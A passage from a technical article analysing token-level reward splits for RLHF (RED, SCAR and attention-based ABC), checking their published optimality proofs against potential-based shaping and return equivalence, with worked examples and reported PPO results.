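| 0 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.5 × (−0.8) = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| −1.0 | 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5 | −0.5 × 1.4 = −0.7 | 0.4 |

The average update favours A by 0.4 in every row. When the prefix score is 1.2, the average of the two final scores, each sample alone gives the right update. When it is −1.0, single samples vary more than under the sparse reward, so training needs more of them to find the same update direction.

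All this assumes that the algorithm adds up every later reward. Li and colleagues mostly train with PPO, which mixes observed rewards with its value network's estimates. They set λ, which controls the mixture, to 0.95 (λ = 1 would use the observed rewards in full). If the value network has fully adjusted to the shaped rewards, the potentials cancel here too. Until then, they cancel only partly. If the network has not adjusted at all, PPO's formula implies that a token's credit changes by minus the score of the current prefix, plus 5 percent of the next prefix's score, 4.75 percent of the one after that, and so on.

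Early in training, RED pushes the policy towards tokens that soon lead to high-scoring prefixes. This helps if those scores predict the final score, but otherwise misleads the policy. The effect fades as the value network learns, and may partly explain why RED speeds up PPO.

### Results with PPO

Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering with Nectar, a dataset of chat prompts with seven ranked responses each, and on summarising Reddit posts with the TL;DR dataset. They fine-tuned three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (LLaMA, LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5) on good answers, then trained each with PPO for three passes over the prompts, using γ = 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.02. They compared RED with the sparse reward and, on two of the base models, with ABC, the attention-weight split of Chan and colleagues.

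The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts. The last two columns show each trained model's win percentage minus its loss percentage when GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from.

| Task and base model | Before PPO | Sparse | ABC | RED | GPT-4 margin, sparse | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
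| Nectar, LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Nectar, Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | – | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| TL;DR, LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | – | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED reached the highest reward-model score in all six rows, though on TL;DR with LLaMA it beat the sparse reward by only 0.004. The margin of wins over losses in GPT-4's judgments rose clearly in three rows and barely changed in the other three. With LLaMA3 on Nectar, RED won more often than the sparse reward (44.5 percent against 38.0) but also lost more often (31.5 against 25.5). When GPT-4 compared the two LLaMA3 models' answers directly, it rated RED's better in 41 percent of cases and the sparse model's better in 29 percent. Twenty human participants, answering ten questions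 each, chose RED's response 42 percent of the time on Nectar and the sparse model's 23.5 percent.

RED and the sparse reward have the same optimum at the same KL coefficient. If two runs end far apart, at least one of them stopped short of that optimum, so these results reflect training speed and don't test the guarantee. On Nectar, the KL divergence from the reference model also rose sharply early in the RED runs, and higher scores generally went with higher divergence. Some of RED's lead may therefore come from drifting further from the reference model in exchange for a higher score. Comparing the runs at equal divergence, or comparing their scores after subtracting the KL penalty, would show how much of the lead remains.

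Li and colleagues also tried RED with RLOO, one of the algorithms that compare each response with others to the same prompt, and report a smaller improvement than with PPO. On Nectar with LLaMA, the score rose from −0.079 to 0.253, a gain of 0.33 compared with 2.02 with PPO, and GPT-4 preferred RED's answers by 52 percent to 31.5 percent. On TL;DR, the gain was 0.003, about the same as PPO's 0.004. They attribute the smaller improvement to RLOO's dependence on the quality and diversity of its samples. But RLOO usually compares the total returns of whole responses, so the prompt's score cancels and RED should change nothing. Unless their version credits tokens separately, the differences between these runs must come from chance.

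Another experiment combined a reward model for helpfulness with one for harm, and split both scores into differences between prefix scores. The guarantee still holds for any fixed weighting, because a weighted sum of two potentials is itself a potential. With LLaMA3 and a fixed weighting, the share of safe responses rose from 58.2 to 65.3 percent, but the helpfulness score fell from 14.87 to 14.24.

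Li and colleagues also suggest that leaving out the prompt score helps, by encouraging exploration on prompts with positive scores and caution on the rest. They tested this by adding the prompt's score back in equal parts across the response's tokens, so that the return equalled the original score. LLaMA's score on Nectar fell from 3.475 to 2.772 on test prompts but barely changed on training prompts (3.345 and 3.339). However, the size of each part depends on the response's final length, so the test also unintentionally changed the rewards-to-go by amounts that depend on later tokens. Adding the whole prompt score back on the last token would have been a cleaner comparison.

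### Random noise in the token rewards

Li and colleagues claim that a split need not be accurate to be useful. They tested this on Nectar by adding random noise to the reward of every token except the last and subtracting the sum of the noise from the last token's reward. The noise was normally distributed with mean zero, and at the highest setting its standard deviation equaled that of the token rewards in the same response. RED still outperformed the sparse reward.

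Suppose the noise in the three-token example is 0.3 on the first token and −0.1 on the second. The rewards become 1.0, −0.6 and 1.1, which still total 1.5. The rewards-to-go change from 1.5, 0.8 and 1.3 to 1.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The second token's reward-to-go falls by 0.3, the noise on the first token, and the last token's falls by 0.2, the combined noise on the first two. In general, the correction at the end cancels a token's own noise and all later noise, so only noise from earlier tokens affects its reward-to-go.

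That remainder is noise that cannot favour one token over another on average. Its size depends on the whole response, through the standard deviation, but it is equally likely to be positive or negative each time. For any given response the noise therefore averages zero and adds nothing to the average REINFORCE update. It only makes single updates less reliable, and a policy can learn despite a good deal of it. The test result matches the theory's prediction, but the test doesn't measure how RED performs when the reward model makes the same error on every unfinished sentence.

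### Scores for unfinished text

Such mistakes are likely, because reward models learn from comparisons of finished responses. *RUDDER* instead trains a network to predict the final return at every step of an episode and rewards each action with the change in the prediction. In the ideal case, where the prediction equals the expected final return, the expected sum of future rewards is zero at every step. RED also uses differences as rewards, but without that training. Li and colleagues argue that the reward model already predicts the final score, but its training does not ensure that.

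The evidence that prefix scores are sensible is thin. Li and colleagues showed 20 people ten responses each, with their token rewards, and asked whether the rewards suited the most important words. They answered "reasonable" in 97 percent of cases, but they had only two options and no alternative split to compare with.

RED's guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of these scores. Suppose the second prefix in the example should score 1.5 but scores 0.7 only because it breaks off mid-phrase. The second token's reward is then −0.5 instead of 0.3, and the last token's is 1.3 instead of 0.5. The second token's reward-to-go is still 0.8, because the last token's reward rises by as much as the second token's falls. Only the last token's reward-to-go changes, and it would change by the same 0.8 whichever token the policy chose there. The bad score acts as a bad baseline, like the −1.0 in the earlier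 table. If two successive prefix scores have the same error, it cancels in the reward between them.

A consistent bias against unfinished text gives the policy no incentive to stop early when γ = 1. If the reward model scored every unfinished text 3 points too low, including the bare prompt, the stop token would earn 3 extra points in every response, regardless of length. With discounting, a later bonus would be worth less. Even at γ = 1, PPO may favour short responses at first, until its value network learns to predict the bonus.

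Erratic prefix scores also make that network's target harder to predict, because the target is now the final score minus the current prefix score. *Beyond Imitation* cites a similar difficulty as a reason to use REINFORCE, which needs no value network.

The loss of learning speed can be serious. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a Q-learning agent on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, which is the true optimal value of every state. With initial Q-values of 0.01, the agent quickly learned a reliable route to the goal. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps, although the shaping and the optimal policy were the same in every run.

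## Shapley-value splits: equal totals instead of potentials

RED's rewards have a potential because each one depends only on text the model has already produced. SCAR, the Shapley split that Cao and colleagues propose, also takes later text into account, so its rewards have no potential and the 1999 theorem does not cover them. At γ = 1, SCAR is still safe because its rewards on every response add up to the original score.

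### How SCAR divides a score

SCAR cuts a finished response into units and treats them as the players in a cooperative game. To compute the value v(S) of a set S of units, it keeps those units in place, replaces the others with empty spaces, and scores the result with the reward model. The value of the full set is the response's ordinary score, and Cao and colleagues define the value of the empty set as zero.

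Now let the units join one at a time, in some order. A unit's marginal contribution is the amount by which v rises when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For unit i out of N,

SV_i = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i.

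The response "Yes, he was, in 1950" scored −0.4 because the date is wrong. It can be split into "Yes, he was" and "in 1950" (with the stop token). Suppose the response scores 0.7 with the date blanked out and −0.6 with only the date left.

| Order of joining | "Yes, he was" adds | "in 1950" adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, he was" first | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | −0.4 − 0.7 = −1.1 | −0.4 |
| "in 1950" first | −0.4 − (−0.6) = 0.2 | −0.6 − 0 = −0.6 | −0.4 |
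| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | −0.85 | −0.4 |

SCAR assigns each unit's value to the unit's last token, so "was" gets a reward of 0.45, the stop token gets −0.85, and the other tokens get 0.

In very short responses, the units are single tokens instead of phrases or sentences. As in RED, a weight α mixes the split with the sparse reward. Cao and colleagues used α = 1 for summaries and 0.8 in their other experiments.

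Ideally, v(S) would be the average score when the current policy fills in the missing units, but SCAR leaves them blank as a practical substitute. Zhang (2025), a SCAR co-author, later argued in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that methods that score unfinished text give the reward model inputs unlike its training data, and that SCAR solves this problem. But a response with blanks is also unlike the finished responses that people compared. As with RED's prefix scores, bad values for incomplete text affect how useful the split is, not whether it preserves the optimum.

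### What the published proof shows

Cao and colleagues state that a policy is optimal under SCAR's rewards exactly when it is optimal under the original ones, and they give a proof.

1. They recall the 1999 theorem, set γ = 1, and write that they need to show that the two rewards differ by a change in potential.
2. They subtract the original reward from SCAR's at each token. The KL penalties cancel. What remains is α times the Shapley reward at that token, and on the last token also minus α times the score.
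3. They add up these differences over the whole response, which gives α times the sum of the Shapley values, minus α times the score.
4. The Shapley values sum to the score, a property called efficiency, so the differences sum to zero and the response has the same return under both rewards.
5. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both, and the same policies are optimal.

After step 2, a proof based on the 1999 theorem would need a function Φ whose change at each token equals the difference. Cao and colleagues never give one, and steps 3 to 5 don't use one. They write in their conclusion that SCAR preserves the optimal policy "via potential-based reward shaping". SCAR does preserve it, but the reason is that the totals are equal. In the example with α = 1, SCAR adds 0.45 on "was" and −0.85 − (−0.4) = −0.45 on the stop token, which sum to zero.

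Efficiency follows from a telescoping sum. In any order of joining, each step starts from the value where the last one ended, so the contributions add up to v(all units) − v(no units). Both orders in the table total −0.4, so the averaged contributions do too.

Cao and colleagues state the theorem without restricting γ, but the proof covers only γ = 1, the value they used in all their experiments.

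### Return equivalence as a theorem

Equal totals are a strict form of the return equivalence that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in *RUDDER*. Ordinary return equivalence compares only each policy's expected return, whereas the strict form requires the expected returns to agree for every episode, which here means every complete response. Redistributing a reward within each episode meets the strict requirement, and *RUDDER* proves that the optimal policies then stay the same. Its theorem allows rewards that depend on the whole sequence, so it covers a split like SCAR's.

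For text generation the theorem and its proof are short.

**Theorem.** Let γ = 1. If each complete response to each prompt has the same total reward under two reward schemes, the schemes have the same optimal policies, with or without a KL penalty.

**Proof.**

1. The expected return of a policy π is Σ P(x) π(y | x) G(x, y), summed over prompts x and responses y, where P(x) is the probability of the prompt and G(x, y) is the total reward of the response.
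2. The two schemes share P, π and G, so π has the same expected return under both.
3. The KL penalty depends only on π and the reference model, so subtracting it keeps the two objectives equal for every policy, and the same policies maximise both. ∎

As with RED's leftover prompt score, the totals may also differ by a constant for each prompt.

The proof holds however a scheme spreads the reward over the tokens, and whether or not a token's reward can be computed before the response ends. For causal token rewards, equal totals already imply a potential, so return equivalence adds something only for hindsight token rewards. It also guarantees less than a potential does, because equal totals preserve only the comparison between complete responses, while a potential preserves the comparison between possible next tokens at every prefix. A learner that judges tokens by their later rewards can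 still go wrong, as the section on equal shares shows.

### Why a Shapley value has no potential

Suppose the model gives the right year and answers "Yes, he was, in 1928", which scores 0.9. With the date blanked out, the text is the same as before and again scores 0.7. Let the date alone score 0.1. The Shapley value of "Yes, he was" is then

½ × [0.7 + (0.9 − 0.1)] = 0.75.

The same words after the same question now earn 0.75 instead of 0.45, because of a date the model chose later. If the added rewards came from a potential, the potential of the prefix "Yes, he was" would have to exceed the prompt's by 0.45 in one response and by 0.75 in the other. A potential gives each prefix only one value, so no potential can produce these rewards.

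A unit's reward depends on later text because later units join before it in some of the orders. If the units could only join from left to right, "Yes, he was" would earn 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 in both responses, and the date would earn −1.1 or 0.2. Those are prefix-score differences like RED's, except that blanks stand in for the missing text. They are strictly causal only if the blanks don't reveal how long the rest of the response is. Averaging over all orders makes the division fair in the game-theoretic sense, but it also turns a causal reward into a hindsight one.

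Arjona-Medina and colleagues anticipated the difficulty. Two of the methods they consider for measuring each step's contribution to a predicted return use information from later in the sequence. They note that these methods may produce non-Markovian rewards with high variance, so they prefer differences between successive predictions.

One could try to remove the hindsight by averaging. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies Shapley values to the actions of reinforcement-learning agents in general. It defines the reward for an action in a given state as the action's average Shapley value over the episodes in which the current policy takes it in that state. If the policy chose the two dates equally often, "Yes, he was" would always earn (0.45 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.6. The dates would keep their values of −0.85 and 0.15, since nothing follows them. The responses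 would then total −0.25 and 0.75, instead of −0.4 and 0.9.

The average total is still 0.25, so this policy's expected return has not changed, but the gap between the two responses has shrunk from 1.3 to 1.0. If we kept these rewards fixed while the policy learned, they would define a different task, with a different optimum under a KL penalty. Recomputing the averages for each new policy keeps each policy's expected return correct, but the reward then changes throughout training and cannot be written in terms of a fixed potential.

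### Whether the sum is exact

SCAR's guarantee depends only on the token rewards summing to the score. In practice, an error in the sum matters only if it differs between responses to the same prompt.

Efficiency means that the unit values add up to v(all units) − v(no units), and Cao and colleagues make this total equal the full score by defining v(no units) as zero. This is valid because the proof works for any function v, but a reward model will rarely score a blank response at exactly zero. They compute the values with SHAP, a software package for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. According to SHAP's *Permutation explainer*, the values add up to the model's output minus a base value, which for text is the output when every unit is blank. SHAP returns the base value separately, so a programmer who uses only the unit values leaves it out of the total.

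Suppose the blank version of "Yes, he was, in 1950" scores −0.3. SHAP's values would then be 0.60 and −0.70. They total −0.1, which is the score of −0.4 minus the base value of −0.3. Each unit receives 0.15 more than before. With N units, the two conventions differ on each unit by the blank score divided by N, because each unit joins first in 1/N of the orders.

If the blank response is identical for every response to a prompt, the missing base value is a constant for each prompt, and the theorem still applies. But if the software replaces each unit with its own blank, longer responses produce longer rows of blanks, which the reward model may score differently. For example, if a short answer scores 0.8 and its blank version −0.1, while a long answer scores 0.7 and its blank version −0.3, the rewards total 0.9 for the short answer and 1.0 for the long one. The long answer then gets the higher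 total despite its lower score. With the summarisation settings of α = 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.05, that shift of 0.2 would multiply the long answer's odds relative to the short one by exp(0.2 / 0.05), or about 55.

SHAP's text-masking tool has a setting that collapses a run of masked tokens into one, which would make all fully masked responses identical. Cao and colleagues don't report whether they used it, or whether they added the base value back.

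The same question applies to Li, Lee and Bareinboim's method, because their Shapley values sum to the outcome minus the outcome when a baseline policy chooses every action. Their proof requires that the baseline outcome carry no information about the action the agent actually took. A row of blanks as long as the response would not meet this requirement, because the policy's tokens determine the length. They use the current policy as the baseline, which makes the difference average zero for every policy, so it can guide learning only if the baseline stays fixed while the policy is updated.

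Shapley values can be approximated without changing their sum. Exact values for 20 units require about a million blanked-out versions of a response, since the number doubles with each unit. SHAP's permutation method uses only some of the orders in which units can be added, but the contributions in each order add up to the same total, so the sum is exact however few orders are used. Li, Lee and Bareinboim estimate the values from random sets of replaced actions. In the basic form of their estimator, the values from one sampled set add up to zero unless the set contains every action, in which case the total is far too large. The sum is therefore right only on average, which is enough to keep expected returns, and so the optimal policy, unchanged.

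SCAR's own shortcut is the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. It considers only orders in which the members of a group join together, so every other group is either wholly present or absent. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer*, the computation then grows with the square of the number of units if the grouping forms a balanced tree. The split changes, but the total stays the same because the contributions in every permitted order still telescope, even with groups nested within groups. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* calls the nested version recursive Owen values, or Winter values. A contributor argues on GitHub that one of the package's main tools computes these rather than Owen values, as stated, but the name does not affect SCAR's guarantee.

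However, Zhang's printed formula for Owen values would break the guarantee, because it gives every unit its group's whole contribution instead of a share. If "in" and "1950" formed a group, each would receive −0.85, and the rewards would total 0.45 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −1.25 instead of −0.4. The error in the total would depend on the group sizes, and therefore on the response. The formula is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the accompanying text describes the correct procedure and the experiments relied on SHAP.

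The training code can remove all of these errors by setting the last token's reward to the score minus the sum of the earlier tokens' rewards, so that the total always equals the score.

### Results and cost

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with the sparse reward, equal shares for all tokens, and ABC (the attention-weight split) on three tasks. GPT-2 small learned to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and OpenLLaMA-7B followed instructions from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. All runs used PPO. The table gives the mean reward-model score on test prompts over five random seeds, with the reported spread.

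| Task | Sparse | Equal shares | ABC | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Instructions | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR scored highest on every task. On film reviews, its lead over ABC may be due to chance, because ABC's spread is wide. On instructions, both equal shares and ABC did worse than the sparse reward, so putting rewards on more tokens does not help by itself. Some spreads are surprisingly small. Separate reinforcement-learning runs seldom agree to two decimal places, and Cao and colleagues don't explain why these did.

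Other language models also judged the outputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred SCAR's summaries to the sparse-reward model's in 61.2 percent of comparisons and to ABC's in 60.3 percent. On the instruction task, GPT-4 Turbo preferred SCAR's responses to the sparse-reward model's in 56.3 percent of comparisons and to ABC's in 54.9 percent.

As with RED, gaps this large suggest that at least one run stopped short of the shared optimum, although Cao and colleagues say they measured these scores after convergence. An error in SCAR's totals could also explain the gaps, and comparing each response's summed token rewards with its reward-model score would test for one. On film reviews, SCAR also earned more reward than the sparse scheme at the same KL divergence from the reference model, which suggests that its lead there did not come merely from drifting further from that model. The RED experiments did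 not include this comparison.

Computing Shapley values requires many extra runs of the reward model. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens as units but only 7 with phrases, and the two versions reached similar rewards. That comparison rests on one run of each, because the token version took too much compute to repeat. The token version also got less reward per GPU hour than ABC, while the phrase version got more than any of the other schemes, though this too is based on a single run of each method.

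## Attention-weight splits: where the published proof falls short and what still holds

Attention Based Credit (ABC), the split that Chan and colleagues published in 2024, was the first of the three schemes to be presented as an application of the 1999 theorem. Its token rewards depend on later text, as SCAR's do, so no potential function can produce them either. ABC still preserves the optimal policy at γ = 1, as claimed, because the token rewards of every response add up to the same multiple of its score, either one or two.

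### Two reward formulas

ABC divides the score in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. That layer computes several sets of weights in parallel. ABC averages them, discards the weights on the prompt, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result for token t is its share, c_t. The reward model already computes the attention weights when it scores a response, so the split adds almost no computation.

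Chan and colleagues give two formulas. The additive one pays each token its share of the score on top of the sparse reward:

new reward = c_t × score + sparse reward.

The mixed one divides the payment between the two, with a weight w from 0 to 1:

new reward = w × c_t × score + (1 − w) × sparse reward.

The two dated answers from the previous section show how attention-weight splits work. "Yes, he was, in 1950" scores −0.4 and "Yes, he was, in 1928" scores 0.9. To keep the arithmetic short, the table treats "Yes, he was" as one token and the date and stop token together as another. The shares are invented. "Yes, he was" has a different share in each response because the attention weights depend on the whole text.

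| Response | Score | Share of opening | Share of date | Mixed reward at w = 1 (opening, date) | Additive reward (opening, date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, he was, in 1950" | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.12, −0.28 | −0.12, −0.68 |
| "Yes, he was, in 1928" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 1.35 |

### The published proof

Chan and colleagues prove their proposition for the additive formula at γ = 1. It states that a language model that is optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original one. To apply the 1999 theorem, they need a potential that rises by c_t × score with each token, and they propose

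Φ(prefix) = score × (sum of the shares of the tokens so far).

One more token adds one more share, so the difference seems to come out right, and the proof ends there.

However, the score and the shares are defined for a complete response, while a potential has to assign a number to a prefix. Chan and colleagues therefore use the completion that the policy would generate from that prefix. They note that this completion is deterministic under greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most likely token, and that the notation extends to sampling "by taking expectations". The proof fails in both cases, and the potential also has the wrong value at the end of the response.

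### Sampling: two potentials for one prefix

When the policy samples its tokens, "Yes, he was" can lead to either date. If 1950 follows, the formula gives this prefix a potential of 0.3 × −0.4 = −0.12. If 1928 follows, the potential is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The same prefix can therefore have two different potentials, so Φ is not a function of the prefix. Equal shares would not fix this, because the scores would still differ.

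Suppose we take expectations, as Chan and colleagues suggest, and the policy chooses the two dates equally often. The prefix then has a single potential, (−0.12 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.165. Choosing 1950 lowers the potential by 0.565, from 0.165 to −0.4, but ABC's bonus for that date is −0.28. The averaged potential is a valid function of the prefix, but it produces different rewards from ABC's.

Averaging the rewards themselves would distort the totals, as it did with Shapley values. It could also reverse the ranking, because the totals would differ only in the rewards on the endings. A response that scores 0.9 with 20 percent of the attention on its ending would earn 0.18 there, while one that scores 0.5 with 60 percent on its ending would earn 0.30. With the averages held fixed, the worse response would have the higher total.

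### Greedy decoding: the wrong reward for every other token

Under greedy decoding, a given policy produces one completion for each prefix, so Φ is a function of the prefix, but that function changes when the policy changes. For example, the potential of "Yes, he was" is −0.12 while the policy's completion gives the year as 1950, and it rises to 0.45 once training changes the year to 1928.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, recount a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that potentials may vary over time without changing the optimal policies. The bonuses in a response still cancel if the amount subtracted on leaving a prefix equals the amount added on reaching it. However, *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers a learned potential for language models, states that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential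 is updated along with the policy, and recommends freezing the potential first.

Tokens that the greedy policy would not choose cause a more serious problem. Suppose the policy prefers 1950, so that Φ("Yes, he was") = −0.12, but training samples 1928. This leads to a different completed response, whose final potential is 0.9. The potential has risen by 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, whereas ABC's bonus for the date is 0.45.

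For any token, writing primes for the completion after the new token, the proposed potential changes by

c′_t × score′ + [score′ × (earlier shares)′ − score × (earlier shares)].

ABC's reward includes only the first term. The bracket is zero when the policy would have produced the token anyway, because the completion then stays the same, but it is generally nonzero for other tokens. In the example it is 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57, which equals the missing amount. The 1999 theorem requires the difference formula to hold for every token at every prefix, because a policy is optimal only if no alternative would do better. The proof shows that the formula holds only for the tokens the policy would already produce.

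### The potential at the end

By the end of a response, the shares add up to 1, so the potential equals the score. In the example, it ends at −0.4 for one date and 0.9 for the other. The theorem requires a terminal potential of zero, or at least the same value for every response to the prompt. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the conditions as a potential that depends on the history before the action and is zero at the end, and ABC's potential meets neither condition.

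Chan and colleagues introduce absorbing states before the proof, but they allow more than one and don't consider the potential at those states. If the terminal potentials are unequal, the bonuses add different amounts to different responses, which the theorem is supposed to rule out. Here the bonuses add −0.4 to the wrong answer and 0.9 to the right one.

The gap matters because the same argument would also justify a harmful reward. The proof never uses the fact that the shares add up to 1, so every step would still follow if each share were 0.5, whatever the length of the response. The four-token answer "Yes, he was", which scores 0.8, would then get a bonus of 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6, for a total of 2.4. The rambling forty-token answer scores only 0.2 but would get a bonus of 40 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.0, for a total of 4.2. The best policy would therefore ramble, even though the reward would be safe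 according to the proof.

Forbes and colleagues give a more general version of the theorem, in which the potential may depend on anything, including later actions. At γ = 1, it requires that, at every step, the expected terminal potential minus the current potential not depend on the action about to be taken. After "Yes, he was", ABC's difference is −0.4 + 0.12 = −0.28 if the policy chooses 1950 and 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 if it chooses 1928, so this version doesn't cover ABC either. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a different argument might still establish the guarantee for ABC.

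### What the totals guarantee

That argument is the theorem on return equivalence from the previous section. Under the mixed formula, the token rewards of a response add up to

w × score × (sum of all shares) + (1 − w) × score = score.

Redistributing the reward doesn't change a response's total reward, for any weight or attention pattern. So at γ = 1 it doesn't change the optimal policies either, whether or not the objective includes a KL penalty.

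This includes w = 1, where the attention rewards replace the sparse reward completely. Chan and colleagues exclude that case, writing that their proposition would not hold. They treat the mixed reward as a scaled-down copy of the original plus a shaping bonus, and at w = 1 none of the original is left. But the guarantee follows just from the formula keeping the total constant, which they observe but cite only to show that the bonus doesn't inflate the reward.

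An experiment by Chan and colleagues also shows that the attention bonus is not potential-based. A potential-based bonus with a proper terminal potential adds the same amount to every response to a prompt, so training on that bonus alone would give a policy no signal to favor good responses over bad ones. When they varied w on film reviews, the reward was highest at w = 1, where the policy is trained only on the attention bonus.

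The additive formula can also be converted into the pure attention reward. Forbes and colleagues make arbitrary bonuses safe by leaving all but the last unchanged and, at γ = 1, setting the last to minus the sum of the earlier ones. For the 1928 answer, the opening keeps its 0.45 and the date receives the sparse reward of 0.9 minus the opening's 0.45, which is 0.45. The mixed formula gives the same rewards at w = 1. However, Forbes and colleagues prove their conversion safe only for bonuses that don't depend on later actions, and ABC's bonuses do depend on them.

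The additive formula counts the score twice, once through the shares and once on the last token. The totals in the example are −0.8 and 1.8 instead of −0.4 and 0.9. Doubling every return leaves the order of policies unchanged, so without a KL penalty the optimum is the same. Chan and colleagues' proposition covers only the reward model's score, with no KL penalty, so it is true even though its proof fails.

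With a penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, as the section on the theorem showed. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to the two dates after this opening and β is 0.5. Under the original reward, the optimal policy chooses 1928 over 1950 with 93 percent probability, since exp(1.3 / 0.5) is about 13.5. Under the additive reward, the probability is 99.5 percent. Doubling β when using the additive formula restores the original optimum. Software that adjusts β to keep the divergence near a target would do roughly the same automatically.

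Two details of the method matter more to this argument than they do in the paper. The first is the rescaling of the shares, which Chan and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Without it, the prompt would keep some of the attention and the response would lose that part of its reward. If one response drew 60 percent of the attention and scored 0.8, while another drew 40 percent and scored 0.9, their totals at w = 1 would be 0.48 and 0.36, so the worse response would receive more reward. The second is that the policy and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for a way to convert rewards between different tokenisers. Any conversion that keeps the total unchanged would be enough for the guarantee.

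### One sign for every token

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. In "Yes, he was, in 1950", the wrong date makes the score negative, so the correct opening receives −0.12. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a response with good and bad parts will score near zero and so have little effect on training.

But zero has no special meaning on the reward model's scale, because adding a constant to every score changes none of the model's predictions, as the first section explained. If we add 1 to both scores, the 1950 answer scores 0.6, with rewards of 0.18 and 0.42. The opening and the wrong date, both penalised before, now earn positive rewards, and the wrong date earns more. The shift doesn't affect RED's differences, since the constant cancels between successive prefixes. It raises all of ABC's totals by 1, which leaves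 the optimal policy unchanged, but the credit ABC gives each token depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

### How later papers treated the claim

The abstract of the paper's 2024 conference proceedings version still describes ABC as equivalent to potential-based shaping. Li and colleagues adopted the mixed formula for RED and cite ABC among the works showing that potential-based shaping preserves optimal behaviour. Cao and colleagues also write that ABC preserves optimality through potential-based shaping. Their three objections to ABC all concern attention as a measure of credit: nothing guarantees that attention weights divide credit fairly, final-layer attention doesn't capture work done in earlier layers, and the weights can't be negative. Neither paper examines ABC's proof, and the problems described above are derived from the proof's formulas, not taken from a published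 critique.

*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) departs further from the theorem. Its method, ARES, trains a transformer to predict an episode's return in control tasks such as simulated walking. For each step, ARES blanks out all the other attention weights in the last row and uses the resulting prediction as that step's reward. These rewards need not add up to the return "or even come close", and Holmes and Chi concede that potential-based methods offer stronger guarantees. They justify ARES only by its practical results. Its similarity to ABC is misleading because ARES lacks the equal totals that make ABC safe.

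Other recent schemes also multiply a score by normalised weights. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) estimates how much the reward would change if a padding token replaced each token, then uses the normalised estimates to divide the reward for each step of a solution among its tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) learns positive weights with a neural network and divides each by their sum. Its argument relies on the token rewards in each part of a response adding up to that part's reward. Return equivalence covers such schemes at γ = 1 if the rewards for the steps or parts add up to the original score. The weights can change during training, since any weights that sum to 1 leave the total unchanged.

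### Chan and colleagues' experiments

Chan and colleagues tested ABC with PPO and γ = 1 on the same three kinds of task that the SCAR experiments later used. GPT-2 wrote film reviews, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J wrote summaries. For dialogue, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered single questions, with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Chan and colleagues call the dialogue task a proof of concept because commercial systems use much more computing power.

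The experiments compared ABC with the sparse reward and with equal shares for all tokens, holding each response's total reward constant across methods. Return equivalence therefore covers the splits tested, none of which had the doubled total that the additive formula produces. The paper does not state the weight w used in the main runs. The table gives the average reward during training with 95 percent confidence intervals.

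| Task | Sparse | Equal shares | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

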